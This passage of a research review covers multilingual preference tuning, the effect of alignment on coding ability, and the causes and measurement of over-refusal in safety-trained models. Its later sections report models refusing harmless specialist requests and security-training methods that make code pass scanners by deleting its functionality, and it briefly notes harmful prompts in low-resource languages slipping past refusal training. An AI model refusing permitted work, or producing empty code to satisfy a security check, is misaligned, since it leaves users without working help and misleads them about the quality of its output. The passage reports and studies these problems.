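CONGRAD then measures the cosine similarity between this direction and the push from each new training example, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. An example that pushes by (0, 1) helps both languages equally and scores 0.95. One that pushes by (1, −1) scores −0.45 because it would help Spanish a little but set Korean back twice as much. Within each language, CONGRAD keeps the highest-scoring half of the examples.

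In the experiment, each model wrote four answers to every prompt, scored them itself and trained with DPO on the best and worst. The prompts were in ten languages, all with plenty of text available, with 100 prompts per language. After five rounds, GPT-4o compared Llama 3 8B's answers with those of its starting version. The trained model's average win rate was 66.5% without filtering and 72.6% with CONGRAD filtering.

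A much simpler filter, which keeps the pairs with the widest gap between the model's own scores, did nearly as well, at 70.6%. For the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the best rounds reached 68.6% with CONGRAD and 67.7% with the simple filter. Much of the benefit may therefore come from discarding doubtful pairs, whether or not the languages conflict.

Training on one language also seems to help the others more than it hurts them. When Li and colleagues trained a separate Llama model on 1,000 prompts in each language, the average win rate was 66.1%. One model trained on all ten languages did just as well with only a tenth as many prompts in each language. The exception was Arabic, where the win rate fell from 71.3% to 64.0%, and CONGRAD recovered less than a point of that. The model may simply have needed more Arabic data.

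### Using English as the guide

English is usually a model's best language, so several methods use it to decide which answers in other languages to reward. These methods need no new human judgments.

*Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplest rule, which is to prefer the answer first written in English. The model answers the same prompt in English and in Russian, for example, then translates each answer into the other language. This gives a pair of answers in each language, and DPO trains the model on both pairs. In the Russian pair, the preferred answer is the one translated from English, and the rejected answer is the original Russian one.

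Two rounds of this raised Llama 3 8B's average win rate over GPT-4 Turbo from 14.7% to 22.2% across five languages. Its English win rate also rose, from 24.9% to 34.1%. In Russian, the starting model often replied in the wrong language, and GPT-4 rated the model's Russian answers 2.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.8 for translations of the model's English answers. Some of the Russian gain probably came from learning to reply in Russian.

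The rule also teaches the model to prefer translated text to text it wrote directly in the language, which is the reverse of the training that Guo and colleagues used to make Chinese sound more natural. This may be worthwhile if the model's direct answers were poor, but if they were already good, the training could make them sound translated.

The same researchers avoid translating answers in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*. They start with a model that has had preference tuning in English and compare it with its earlier version. As in DPO, the ratio between the probabilities the two models give an answer acts as a reward:

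reward = β log[π(y|x_en)/π_ref(y|x_en)] − α|y|

Here y is an answer in, say, Spanish, and x_en is the English prompt with an instruction to reply in Spanish. The last term penalizes length. The model writes ten answers to each Spanish prompt, and DPO uses the ones with the highest and lowest rewards.

In four other European languages, GPT-4o agreed with the reward's choice for 65% of pairs on average when the prompt was in English, compared with 56% when the prompt was in the same language as the answer. Translating the answers into English before scoring them reduced agreement to 47%, slightly worse than guessing. After two rounds, the average length-adjusted win rate rose from 12.3% to 18.2%. In a separate run on lower-resource languages, the unadjusted win rate rose from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili.

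Because an English answer can be wrong and so a poor guide, *CM-Align* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) has the model write 30 English answers and chooses the one that agrees best with the rest. In each other language, it labels the answer closest to that English reference as preferred and the furthest as rejected. For math, it checks whether the final numbers match. For code, it compares the programs, and for general questions it compares numerical representations of meaning. On the math prompts, the chosen English answer was correct 91% of the time, compared with 81% for one picked at random.

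With this method, Llama 3.2 3B's average score rose from 58.8% to 65.1% on grade-school math in ten languages, and from 29.4% to 47.4% on programming tasks described in seven languages. The gains extended to languages left out of training. However, the method would still reward an answer that matches the English reference in meaning but sounds translated.

The fourth method, from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, ranks four answers to each prompt. For a Swahili prompt, the order is good Swahili, good English, bad Swahili, bad English. This method, called CRPO, trains on every pair in the ranking:

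loss = Σ Δ_ij log(1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

Answer i should rank above answer j, and s is the same log-probability ratio that DPO uses, so each term is a DPO loss multiplied by a weight, Δ_ij. The weight depends partly on the model's current ranking and partly on the values assigned to the four answers, which are 9, 7, 5 and 4. Good Swahili is valued 4 points above bad Swahili and 2 points above good English, so quality counts for more than replying in the right language. CRPO combines this loss with SFT on the good Swahili answer, and the SFT term gets four-fifths of the total weight.

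Lee and colleagues compared CRPO with a combination of SFT and ordinary DPO. GPT-5 judged both against a model that had only SFT, so a 50% win rate means preference tuning made no difference. The win rates below are adjusted for length.

| Model | Swahili, DPO | Swahili, CRPO | Bengali, DPO | Bengali, CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38.6% | 44.1% | 34.9% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.2% | 61.8% | 34.8% | 53.9% |
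| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 50.8% | 24.6% | 48.7% |

Ordinary DPO made all three models worse in Swahili and Bengali, although it improved them in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean. CRPO reversed the loss in Llama 3 and roughly canceled it in Mistral, but Llama 2 still did worse than with SFT alone. These losses are among the clearest signs that preference tuning can harm low-resource languages even when the training data includes them. The judge also penalized answers in the wrong language, so part of the loss may come from models failing to reply in Swahili or Bengali.

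### What the findings of no loss cover

Three of these methods have before-and-after scores on multilingual versions of the knowledge test MMLU and of ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science. The scores are averages across languages, after the last round of training.

| Method | Model | MMLU, before | MMLU, after | ARC, before | ARC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONGRAD | Llama 3 8B | 48.7% | 48.9% | 72.2% | 72.3% |
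| CONGRAD | Gemma 2 2B | 38.9% | 39.2% | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| Language-imbalance rewarding | Llama 3 8B | 56.7% | 56.9% | 42.3% | 43.2% |
| Implicit cross-lingual rewarding | Llama 3 8B | 53.5% | 53.6% | 46.5% | 46.7% |

No average score fell, and no change reached one point. This is good evidence that preference tuning on a few thousand prompts need not erase what a model knows in well-resourced languages, but it does not show that the methods themselves prevented a loss. In the CONGRAD experiment, training on all the data, including the conflicts, gave slightly higher scores than filtering did, so the filter had no loss to prevent on these tests.

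The averages also leave out the languages most at risk, including Swahili and Bengali. Lee and colleagues did test knowledge in Swahili, but they compared CRPO only with other kinds of preference tuning, not with the model before tuning. Llama 2 scored about 25% in Swahili on questions with four options, about what guessing would give, so it had little measurable knowledge to lose.

Fluency is the largest omission. Multiple-choice scores can hold steady while written answers get worse, as happened with the RefusEU models. Win rates do cover writing, but a judge may well prefer a fuller answer even if its German is slightly stiffer. Separate fluency ratings by native speakers, like those in the Norwegian study of on-policy training, would show whether these methods make answers fuller but less fluent.

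### When one language gains and others lose

Training a model to improve its weaker languages can make its English worse. When Yang and colleagues used SFT on the translated answers instead of DPO, the average win rate rose from 14.7% to 18.3%, but the English win rate fell from 24.9% to 21.9%. English improved with DPO, perhaps because the training included English pairs and so kept rewarding good English answers.

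Language-imbalance rewarding can also make a model worse in languages other than English. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.2 3B, the model's English win rate over GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 64.1% to 72.9%, but its Spanish win rate fell from 27.7% to 7.0% and its French from 24.5% to 6.1%. Its programming score fell from 29.4% to 16.1%, though the method did better on programming with two other models, including one of the same size. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the method fails when a model translates badly, because its faulty translations become the preferred answers. That is plausible, but they were testing a rival to their own method and ran it for only one round.

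The two teams also report different math scores for Llama 3 8B, which shows how much the results depend on the test setup. Yang and colleagues measured 45.6% in Spanish and 48.8% in Russian before training, and 64.0% and 62.0% after two rounds of it. Zhang and colleagues gave the same model the same test and measured 63.6% in both languages before any training. Much of the apparent gain may therefore have been skill the model already had but did not show under the first team's setup.

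A study of Greek shows how easily testers could mistake such effects for forgetting. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used SFT to teach models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek before answering. The training targeted a skill rather than safety, but it carries the same risk of strengthening one language while weakening others. The 118,092 training examples included about 5,200 in English to guard against forgetting.

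Before training, none of 1,000 reasoning traces sampled on Greek questions was in Greek. Afterwards, the models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. Their Greek became more grammatical, and their general ability scores in Greek and English stayed within a few points of the starting models'. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that training caused no forgetting.

The researchers had reason to be wary of small differences. They trained one model three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and some starting values. It scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the Greek benchmark, compared with 77.2% before this training. The second run alone would have suggested serious forgetting. They estimated that reliably detecting a true difference of 3.2 points would take about 40 runs of each version. Preference tuning usually changes a model less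 than SFT does, so its results may vary less, but CONGRAD's two-point lead over the simpler filter may still be due to chance.

Answer format was part of the problem. In the low-scoring run, the model left out the requested final answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. When the line was missing, the scoring program searched the rest of the text for an answer, which is less reliable. Format can't explain the whole drop, though. Changing only the seed also made one model answer "unknown" to most of the logic questions whose correct answer was "true".

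Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers later fixed most of the format failures. The share of answers without the requested line fell from 24% to 2.5%, while a control run with random rewards showed no such improvement. The models still reasoned in Greek 98% of the time, although the reward covered only accuracy. However, after SFT the models followed an explicit instruction to think in English less than half the time, and reinforcement learning raised that rate by only 9 points. They could still reason in English when the question was in English, so SFT had weakened their control over which language to use more than their ability to reason in English.

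The table lists what each method requires and how its developers tested it. "Preferred answers" are comparisons by another language model.

| Study | Method | Data needed | Languages tested | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aakanksha and colleagues | Mixing safety and ordinary data | Harmful prompts by native speakers, translated ordinary prompts | English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian, Arabic | Harm, preferred answers, translation |
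| Lin and colleagues | Model merging | The weights from before and after alignment | English, and French into English | Translation, reading, common sense |
| Li and colleagues | CONGRAD | 1,000 prompts, mostly translated | Ten well-resourced languages, plus Hindi, Vietnamese and Russian | Preferred answers, knowledge, science |
| Yang and colleagues | Language-imbalance rewarding | 1,000 prompts and their translations | English, Spanish, Russian, German, French, plus languages left out of training | Preferred answers, knowledge, math |
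| *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* | Rewards from an English-tuned model | 3,000 prompts and their translations, the model's earlier version | English, Spanish, Russian, German, French, Bengali, Swahili, Thai | Preferred answers, knowledge |
| Zhang and colleagues | CM-Align | 1,500 to 4,500 prompts per task and their translations | English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Russian, plus up to five left out of training | Math, code, preferred answers |
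| Lee and colleagues | CRPO | 3,000 English preference pairs and their translations | English, Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili, Bengali | Preferred answers, knowledge, reading |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | SFT with some English, then reinforcement learning | 118,092 mostly Greek examples, questions with checkable answers | Greek, English | Accuracy, reasoning language, grammar, answer format |

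## Does alignment make models worse at writing code?

Training a large model to be a helpful and harmless assistant seems to harm its coding ability little, and may improve it. Small models lose coding ability more often. The biggest losses come from training for secure code, because a model can avoid vulnerabilities by writing programs that do less.

### Chat training and Python

In an early test, Bai and colleagues (2022) found that RLHF lowered the Python coding scores of small models and raised those of larger ones. They took models that Anthropic had trained further on Python and gave them the company's usual RLHF, whose conversations contained hardly any programming. They then tested the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems in which a model completes a Python function from its description and a program runs the result against tests. The results leave out a 3-billion-parameter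 model whose training was unstable.

Coding ability is usually measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs written for a problem passes all its tests. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem, two independent attempts give it a 51% chance (1 − 0.7²), but two near-identical attempts leave it close to 30%. RLHF tends to make a model's answers more alike, so it could raise pass@1 and still lower pass@100. Bai and colleagues tested this by comparing their 52-billion-parameter model with and without RLHF, using the best sampling settings for each. The RLHF version scored higher at every k they tried, up to 100.

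The gain from RLHF was modest, though. As in the team's general tests, examples in the prompt could replace RLHF, and a couple of coding examples worked slightly better than RLHF did. When the prompt contained buggy code, RLHF gave no advantage.

### Preference tuning aimed at code

Preference tuning can lower coding scores even when it is meant to improve code. Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, tested five open models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. From each model's own programs, they collected tens of thousands of pairs, each with one program that passed its tests and one that failed. They trained the models with SFT on the passing programs, then with either DPO or BoNBoN. BoNBoN combines SFT on the best of several answers with a comparison between the best and the worst, so that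 the model learns to produce in one attempt what it would otherwise find by sampling many times.

Functional tests measured whether the code worked and, in one case, how fast it ran. For a separate set of training pairs, GPT-3.5 rated non-functional qualities out of 10: readability, style, complexity and efficiency, explanations, and instruction-following. The table shows the instruction-tuned versions. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with many more tests per problem.

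| Model | HumanEval+, before | After SFT | After DPO | After BoNBoN | Quality, before | Quality, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.1% | 80.5% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 7.59 | 7.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.9% | 52.4% | 50.6% | 48.2% | 5.42 | 6.53 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 31.7% | 33.5% | 31.7% | 29.9% | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 62.8% | 58.5% | 62.8% | 59.8% | 3.35 | 3.32 |
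| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 64.0% | 65.9% | 65.9% | 64.0% | 6.19 | 6.20 |

Llama 3 got worse after SFT, and neither method restored its score. It ended up solving 7 fewer of the 164 problems after DPO and 11 fewer after BoNBoN. A drop of that size on one test could be chance, but the DPO version also did worse in six of the seven categories of EvoEval, a set of problems rewritten to exclude anything a model could have memorized. That matters because *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) found large losses on HumanEval+ that did not recur on programming contests held after the models' training.

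Across the study, when SFT lowered a model's performance, later tuning fully restored it in only 25% of cases. In one of those cases, DPO returned DeepSeek Coder 1.3B exactly to its starting score on HumanEval+.

Llama 3's functional scores fell, but its quality scores rose, from 6.03 to 6.45 for readability and from 5.21 to 6.85 for complexity and efficiency. Because the two goals had separate training data, this doesn't show that making the code more readable made it less likely to work. The judge's scores are also rough, since they were within three points of a human's score in 85% of checks, and three points is a wide margin on a ten-point scale.

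The base versions gained more, but some of their starting scores look artificially low. Sivapiran and Uddin put CodeLlama's base version at 3.0% on HumanEval, while He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, measured 28.6% for the same model. The gap suggests a problem with the prompt format. The low starting score also makes the study's worst failure, a 40% drop for that model, less alarming, because it was a drop from five solved problems to three. Llama 3's base version improved from 37.2% to 53.0% with DPO, but Meta's own instruction-tuned version had scored 61.0% before the experiment.

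### Training for fewer vulnerabilities

Models often write code that works but that an attacker could exploit, such as code that passes a user's text straight into a system command. Developers can train models to avoid this, and the first reports suggested that doing so caused almost no loss of coding ability.

He and colleagues' method, SafeCoder, adds security examples to ordinary instruction tuning. Each example contains a vulnerable program and its repaired version, mostly taken from fixes on GitHub. In one pair, the only difference is the length of an encryption key, 1,024 bits in the vulnerable program and 2,048 in the secure one. Training concentrates on the tokens that differ:

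secure program: −Σ m_t log P(o_t)

vulnerable program: −Σ m_t log(1 − P(o_t))

Here P(o_t) is the probability the model assigns to token o_t, and m_t is 1 for tokens that differ and 0 for the rest. The first loss makes "2048" more likely and the second makes "1024" less likely. The shared code has no direct effect on either loss.

Across six models, the share of secure programs rose from 59–70% with ordinary instruction tuning to 89–93% with SafeCoder. HumanEval scores fell in all six, but only by 0.9 to 2.7 points, and a second coding test showed no consistent loss. Security mostly did not improve for kinds of vulnerability missing from the training data.

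In *ProSec*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) used preference tuning instead. They prompted a model with tasks likely to produce vulnerable code, told it what was wrong and had it write a fix, then trained it to prefer the fix to the vulnerable code. A model trained only on these pairs may add security checks everywhere, even where they break the program, so they added "normal" pairs that train it to prefer ordinary code for ordinary requests. ProSec cut CodeLlama's share of vulnerable programs from 52% to 26%, and the model's average score on a multilingual version of HumanEval rose from 24.9% to 29.0%.

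Both teams tested code for security on one set of tasks and for correctness on another, so their results don't show whether the secure programs worked. He et al. also discarded programs that would not compile before calculating the security score.

### How code can look safer by doing less

Suppose a model writes ten programs. Five work and are secure, three work but are vulnerable, one is secure but broken, and one is vulnerable and broken. Training then teaches the model to leave out the risky lines in the four vulnerable programs, but the three that worked stop working without those lines. All ten programs now pass a security scan, so the security score rises from 60% to 100%. The share that work falls from 80% to 50%, and the share that are both working and secure stays at 50%, so developers have no more programs they can safely use than before.

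*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) describes a task that asked for code to create files containing random numbers. DeepSeek Coder's program passed every functional test but let an attacker write outside the intended folder. With CodeGuard+, which steers the choice of tokens without retraining the model, the output contained only the import lines and the function's first line. A scanner found no problems in this code because it didn't do anything.

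The team looked at cases in which a security method had turned DeepSeek Coder's working but vulnerable code into broken code that passed security scanners. In 60% of SafeCoder's cases, the method had deleted the risky code. In another 25%, the new program was still vulnerable, but the scanners had missed it.

A smaller test by Xu and colleagues similarly shows that measuring security alone can mislead, because the model that wrote the least vulnerable code also solved the fewest ordinary problems. The starting model wrote vulnerable code 41% of the time and solved 43% of the problems. When the team kept only a tenth of the normal pairs, vulnerable code fell to 6%, but the model solved just 15% of the problems. With seven-tenths of the pairs, the model wrote vulnerable code 26% of the time and solved 45% of the problems.

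### Testing both on the same program

Earlier methods looked much worse once researchers scored security and function together. Dai and colleagues checked programs that were both working and secure before any intervention. On one large benchmark, SafeCoder broke 73% of these programs for CodeLlama and 21% for Qwen2.5-Coder. The programs had no detected vulnerabilities to remove, so deleting risky lines cannot fully explain the damage.

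Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared both methods with their own, SecCoderX, in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*. The last three columns of the table come from the same security-sensitive tasks. "Function" is a language model's rating of how fully the code met the request. The combined score is the average of that rating, with every vulnerable program counted as zero.

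| Version | HumanEval+, pass@1 | HumanEval+, pass@10 | Secure | Function | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.0% | 57.3% | 64.5% | 36.3% | 21.0% |
| with ProSec | 26.0% | 34.8% | 77.0% | 13.9% | 9.6% |
| with SafeCoder | 34.9% | 68.9% | 79.1% | 25.9% | 18.7% |
| with SecCoderX | 28.3% | 59.2% | 73.6% | 38.6% | 25.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 79.9% | 92.7% | 61.5% | 54.3% | 32.0% |
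| with ProSec | 59.5% | 77.4% | 69.3% | 25.7% | 16.1% |
| with SafeCoder | 62.1% | 89.6% | 67.9% | 39.4% | 24.3% |
| with SecCoderX | 82.7% | 90.9% | 69.4% | 56.5% | 37.3% |

The CodeLlama rows show how the original studies could miss the damage. SafeCoder improved the model on HumanEval+, and ProSec left its first-attempt success rate (pass@1) unchanged, yet both made it worse at the security-sensitive tasks. ProSec also lowered the model's success rate within ten attempts (pass@10) by more than 22 points.

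Wu and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, and the comparison may be unfair to SafeCoder. Jingxuan He and colleagues built SafeCoder for use during instruction tuning and said that it did not cover models that were already tuned. Wu and colleagues compared it with finished, instruction-tuned models, so some of Qwen's 18-point loss on HumanEval+ may come from that mismatch. However, both older methods also reduced functional correctness in both models on a second benchmark, which ran tests on the code.

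Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result on 180 Python tasks. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, they found that 37% to 60% of the "secure" outputs from earlier methods did not work. Their tests check security as well as function, so some of those failures may be vulnerabilities that the scanners overlooked.

SecCoderX avoids most of the loss by making empty code unprofitable. It uses reinforcement learning, and its reward compares each new program with the one the model wrote before training:

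reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

The format score is 1 if the answer is laid out correctly. Security is 2 if a reward model finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. Length is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, and −2 if it is less than half as long. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the program's structure matches the original's.

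A secure program of normal length with a similarity of 0.8 earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6. A vulnerable program of normal length earns 2. A correctly formatted but empty program, with no similarity to the original, earns 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × 1 = −3, so the model earns more for vulnerable code than for an empty program. The method still lowered Qwen's function score on the benchmark with real tests, from 60.2% to 56.1%.

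### What this means for the strongest models

Nearly all of these losses were found in open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, most of them released in 2024 or earlier. Current leading models have had far more alignment training and are far better at programming. Kadam reports that by September 2026 the best system solved 97% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. However, OpenAI had stopped using the test because its problems had probably appeared in models' training data. Among thirteen current models Kadam tested, the more capable ones also wrote more secure and more maintainable code, but not faster code.

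That makes a large, unavoidable loss from alignment very unlikely. Some loss is still possible, because none of these studies compares a current leading model before and after alignment. Developers also use automatic tests to train such models on code, which could repair damage from other training. The largest model that these studies tested before and after alignment, Bai and colleagues' 52-billion-parameter model, improved.

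Security is still a weakness of coding agents. On SusVibes, a set of tasks from real software projects, Kadam found that leading agents wrote working but insecure code about four times in ten. Asking for security in the prompt can bring back the trade-off between secure and working code, even without retraining. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks, five times each. When the prompt asked for secure as well as working code, the share of programs that were secure rose from 87.1% to 91.2%, but the share that worked fell from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share that were both secure and working rose only slightly, from 86.7% to 87.9%.

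These models may well have the skill but not apply it. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that, among working solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the secure ones more often included planning, coding and testing aimed at the relevant security risk. Showing a model the security tests in advance can prompt some of that work. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tried this, mostly on smaller models. The share of programs that were both working and secure rose by an average of 19.3 percentage points, although it fell in two of nine settings.

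## Why do safety-trained models refuse legitimate specialist requests?

Specialists often have to discuss harm or use words that suggest it. A toxicologist asks about lethal doses, a database administrator about killing processes, and a prosecutor about how burglars get into houses. Safety tuning trains a model to refuse harmful requests that use the same vocabulary. The model then also tends to refuse other requests that it represents similarly.

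Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave an early description of the problem in *XSTest*, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful. Meta's Llama 2 70B refused to explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, even though its reply showed it had recognized the game. *XSTest* attributes this to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words. Three papers from 2026 examine how training produces this sensitivity.

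### How refusal spreads

Each training example changes the model's weights, so it also changes the model's answers to other prompts. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe the size of this side effect with a similarity term, K:

ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

Here x is the harmful prompt in the training data, y is the refusal, and x′ is another prompt. K compares the gradients of the model's output for the two prompts, and is large when changing the same weights affects both outputs in a similar way.

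Suppose a model had only two weights and a single refusal score for each prompt. The gradient of that score might be (3, 1) for "How do I kill my neighbor?", (2, 1) for "How do I kill a Python process?" and (0, 1) for "How do I bake bread?". Their dot products with the first gradient are 10, 7 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step that trains the model to refuse the first question raises the log-odds of refusing the three questions by 1.0, 0.7 and 0.1. If the model starts with a 10% chance of refusing each question, three such steps raise those chances to 69%, 48% and 13%, even though the model was trained only on the first question.

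Lu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train three base models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but all three refused over 20% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Early in training, the smallest model's probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10%.

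K between harmful prompts and prompts that only sound harmful was high from the start and stayed fairly stable, so ordinary safety tuning did not teach the models to separate them. The team measured only the size of K, which doesn't show whether an update raises or lowers refusal, but the rising refusal rates show that updates raised it.

### The harmless parts of harmful requests

A request to break into an office filing cabinet and steal documents contains harmless parts, such as the office, the cabinet and the documents. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls these parts refusal triggers. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt, then reword the result in three stages, each less like the original. They tested a Llama 3 model from which another developer had removed refusals. The table shows how often it refused these harmless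 requests before and after safety tuning.

| Version of the request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Same content, new wording | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Most details dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% |

Removing content from the requests changed how often the model refused, but rewording them made almost no difference, so the model was reacting to more than particular words. It refused almost half of the requests even when they had lost most of their detail. In a separate test on everyday chat prompts, the prompts that a tuned Llama 2 refused were closer to the triggers in its internal representations than those it answered.

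An obvious solution is to train on harmless requests with helpful answers as well. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, offer a reason why this may not be enough. For a harmless prompt x, they define the model's preference for refusing as

m = log p(refusal | x) − log p(helpful answer | x)

An update on harmful examples changes m by approximately

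η (g_refuse · g_harm − g_help · g_harm)

where η is the learning rate, g_harm is the gradient from the harmful examples, and the other two are the gradients for refusing and for answering x. If the dot products are 5 and 2 and η is 0.1, m rises by 0.3, which makes refusal about 35% more likely relative to the helpful answer.

In Llama 2 7B, the gradient from harmful examples matched the refusal gradient better than the helpful one. Refusals are repetitive, so their gradients point in a few shared directions and add up, while gradients from harmless examples are more scattered. Chen and colleagues also found that harmful and harmful-sounding prompts looked distinct at layer 13 of 32 but overlapped more in later layers. That evidence is weaker because it comes from plots that reduce thousands of dimensions to a few.

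### How XSTest and OR-Bench measure over-refusal

XSTest has 250 harmless questions of ten types, including figures of speech, definitions and historical events. Another 200 questions are harmful versions with a few words changed, so a model can't do well overall by answering everything. Röttger and colleagues labeled the answers by hand. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 22%. Without its original system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), it fully refused 14% and partly refused 16%.

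*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) generated 80,000 prompts automatically. A lightly moderated model wrote harmful requests in ten categories and turned each into five versions meant to be harmless. Three other models then voted on whether each version was safe. A version they rejected could still qualify if an unmoderated model gave it a safe answer. A "hard" subset contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused, and a separate set of 600 harmful prompts tests safety.

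Some refusals of the hard prompts may be correct. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass moderation, or about 1,400 of the 80,000, are actually harmful. That is more than the hard subset contains. The share of harmful prompts is probably higher in the hard subset, because it was built from the prompts that models refuse most often.

Even so, refusal rates on the hard subset have fallen quickly, from 96% for Llama 2 70B to 38% for Llama 3 70B and 3% for Llama 3.1 70B.

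Neither test uses requests from working specialists, so a low score doesn't guarantee that a model will help them. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusals on five of eight biomedical benchmarks, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%. On two of them, refusals were concentrated in basic science questions, such as how receptors work. Basic science content didn't explain the refusals on a rare-disease benchmark, and some refusals may come from Anthropic's external safeguards, so the results are not a clean test of the trigger account.

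### Do safer models refuse more harmless requests?

Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89). Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) seem to contradict this in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. Across 21 open models, they found almost no correlation (−0.032) between refusing harmless prompts and giving harmful answers.

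One unusual model accounts for much of that result. Airavata, from India, refused far more harmless OR-Bench prompts than any other model and still gave many harmful answers. Without it, the correlation in the audit's published figures is about −0.40, which suggests a moderate trade-off but could be chance with 20 models. The two studies also measured safety differently, as Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful prompts, while the audit counted both refusals and safe answers. The audit's two automated judges agreed closely on over-refusal but much less on which answers were harmful.

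However, a model can avoid harmful answers without refusing many harmless requests. Qwen 2.5 72B refused 0.3% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts and gave no harmful answers to the harmful ones. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes a method for strengthening safety that raised over-refusal slightly in one small model and left it unchanged or slightly lower in the others.

The audit also shows that a model can do well on one over-refusal test and badly on the other:

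| Model | Harmless prompts refused, OR-Bench | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | Harmful answers, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Teuken 7B | 4.6% | 11.1% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 29.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

XSTest uses short questions that contain an alarming word or phrase, while many OR-Bench prompts concern sensitive subjects without using one. Llama 3 8B, for example, refused to help create a website for debatable content. A model that reacts mainly to words should do worse on XSTest, and one that avoids whole topics should do worse on OR-Bench. The results for Teuken and Airavata fit this explanation, but the audit did not test it. A security team would need to know about both kinds of refusal because its requests combine alarming words with a sensitive subject.

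### Over-refusal in other languages

If refusal spreads from the training examples, it should be most common in the languages of those examples. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*. Their benchmark, MORBench, has 8,400 prompts in seven languages. They generated harmless prompts as OR-Bench does, then used models' internal representations to select those the models were most likely to refuse. Llama 2 7B, whose pretraining data was about 90% English, refused 61% of the English prompts but 16% of the Japanese, 8% of the French, 6% of the Chinese and 1% of the Italian ones.

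Pan and colleagues suggest that models are more cautious in languages with less safety data, but the much higher refusal rate in English is evidence against this. The comparison is rough because they generated the prompts separately in each language, so the English ones may sound more harmful. Prompt selection also has a large effect, as the same model refused only 6% of the English prompts in the pool they chose from.

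*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar contrast in a newer model, GPT-5.2, which refused 169 neutral prompts about demographic groups in English and none in Swahili.

A model that refuses fewer legitimate requests in other languages may also fail to refuse harmful ones. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused all 100 test prompts in English but only 7% in Somali. *PowerBench* (2026) cites evidence from four open models that harmful prompts in four African languages keep their meaning inside the model but do not activate the refusal mechanism it learned in English.

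Over-refusal is not always rarer outside English. *TukaBench* (2026) reports that models often refused close to half of its harmless prompts across English and six African languages, and gave more off-topic answers in the African languages. Explaining a professional purpose can also increase refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that claims of legal authority had this effect in four small models, more so in French than in German.

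### Training models to refuse less

As a remedy, Xue and colleagues turn the triggers into training examples with helpful answers. Filing cabinets and documents then appear in both harmful and harmless requests, so the model has to learn what separates the two. The team compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. All figures are for the Llama 3 model without refusals.

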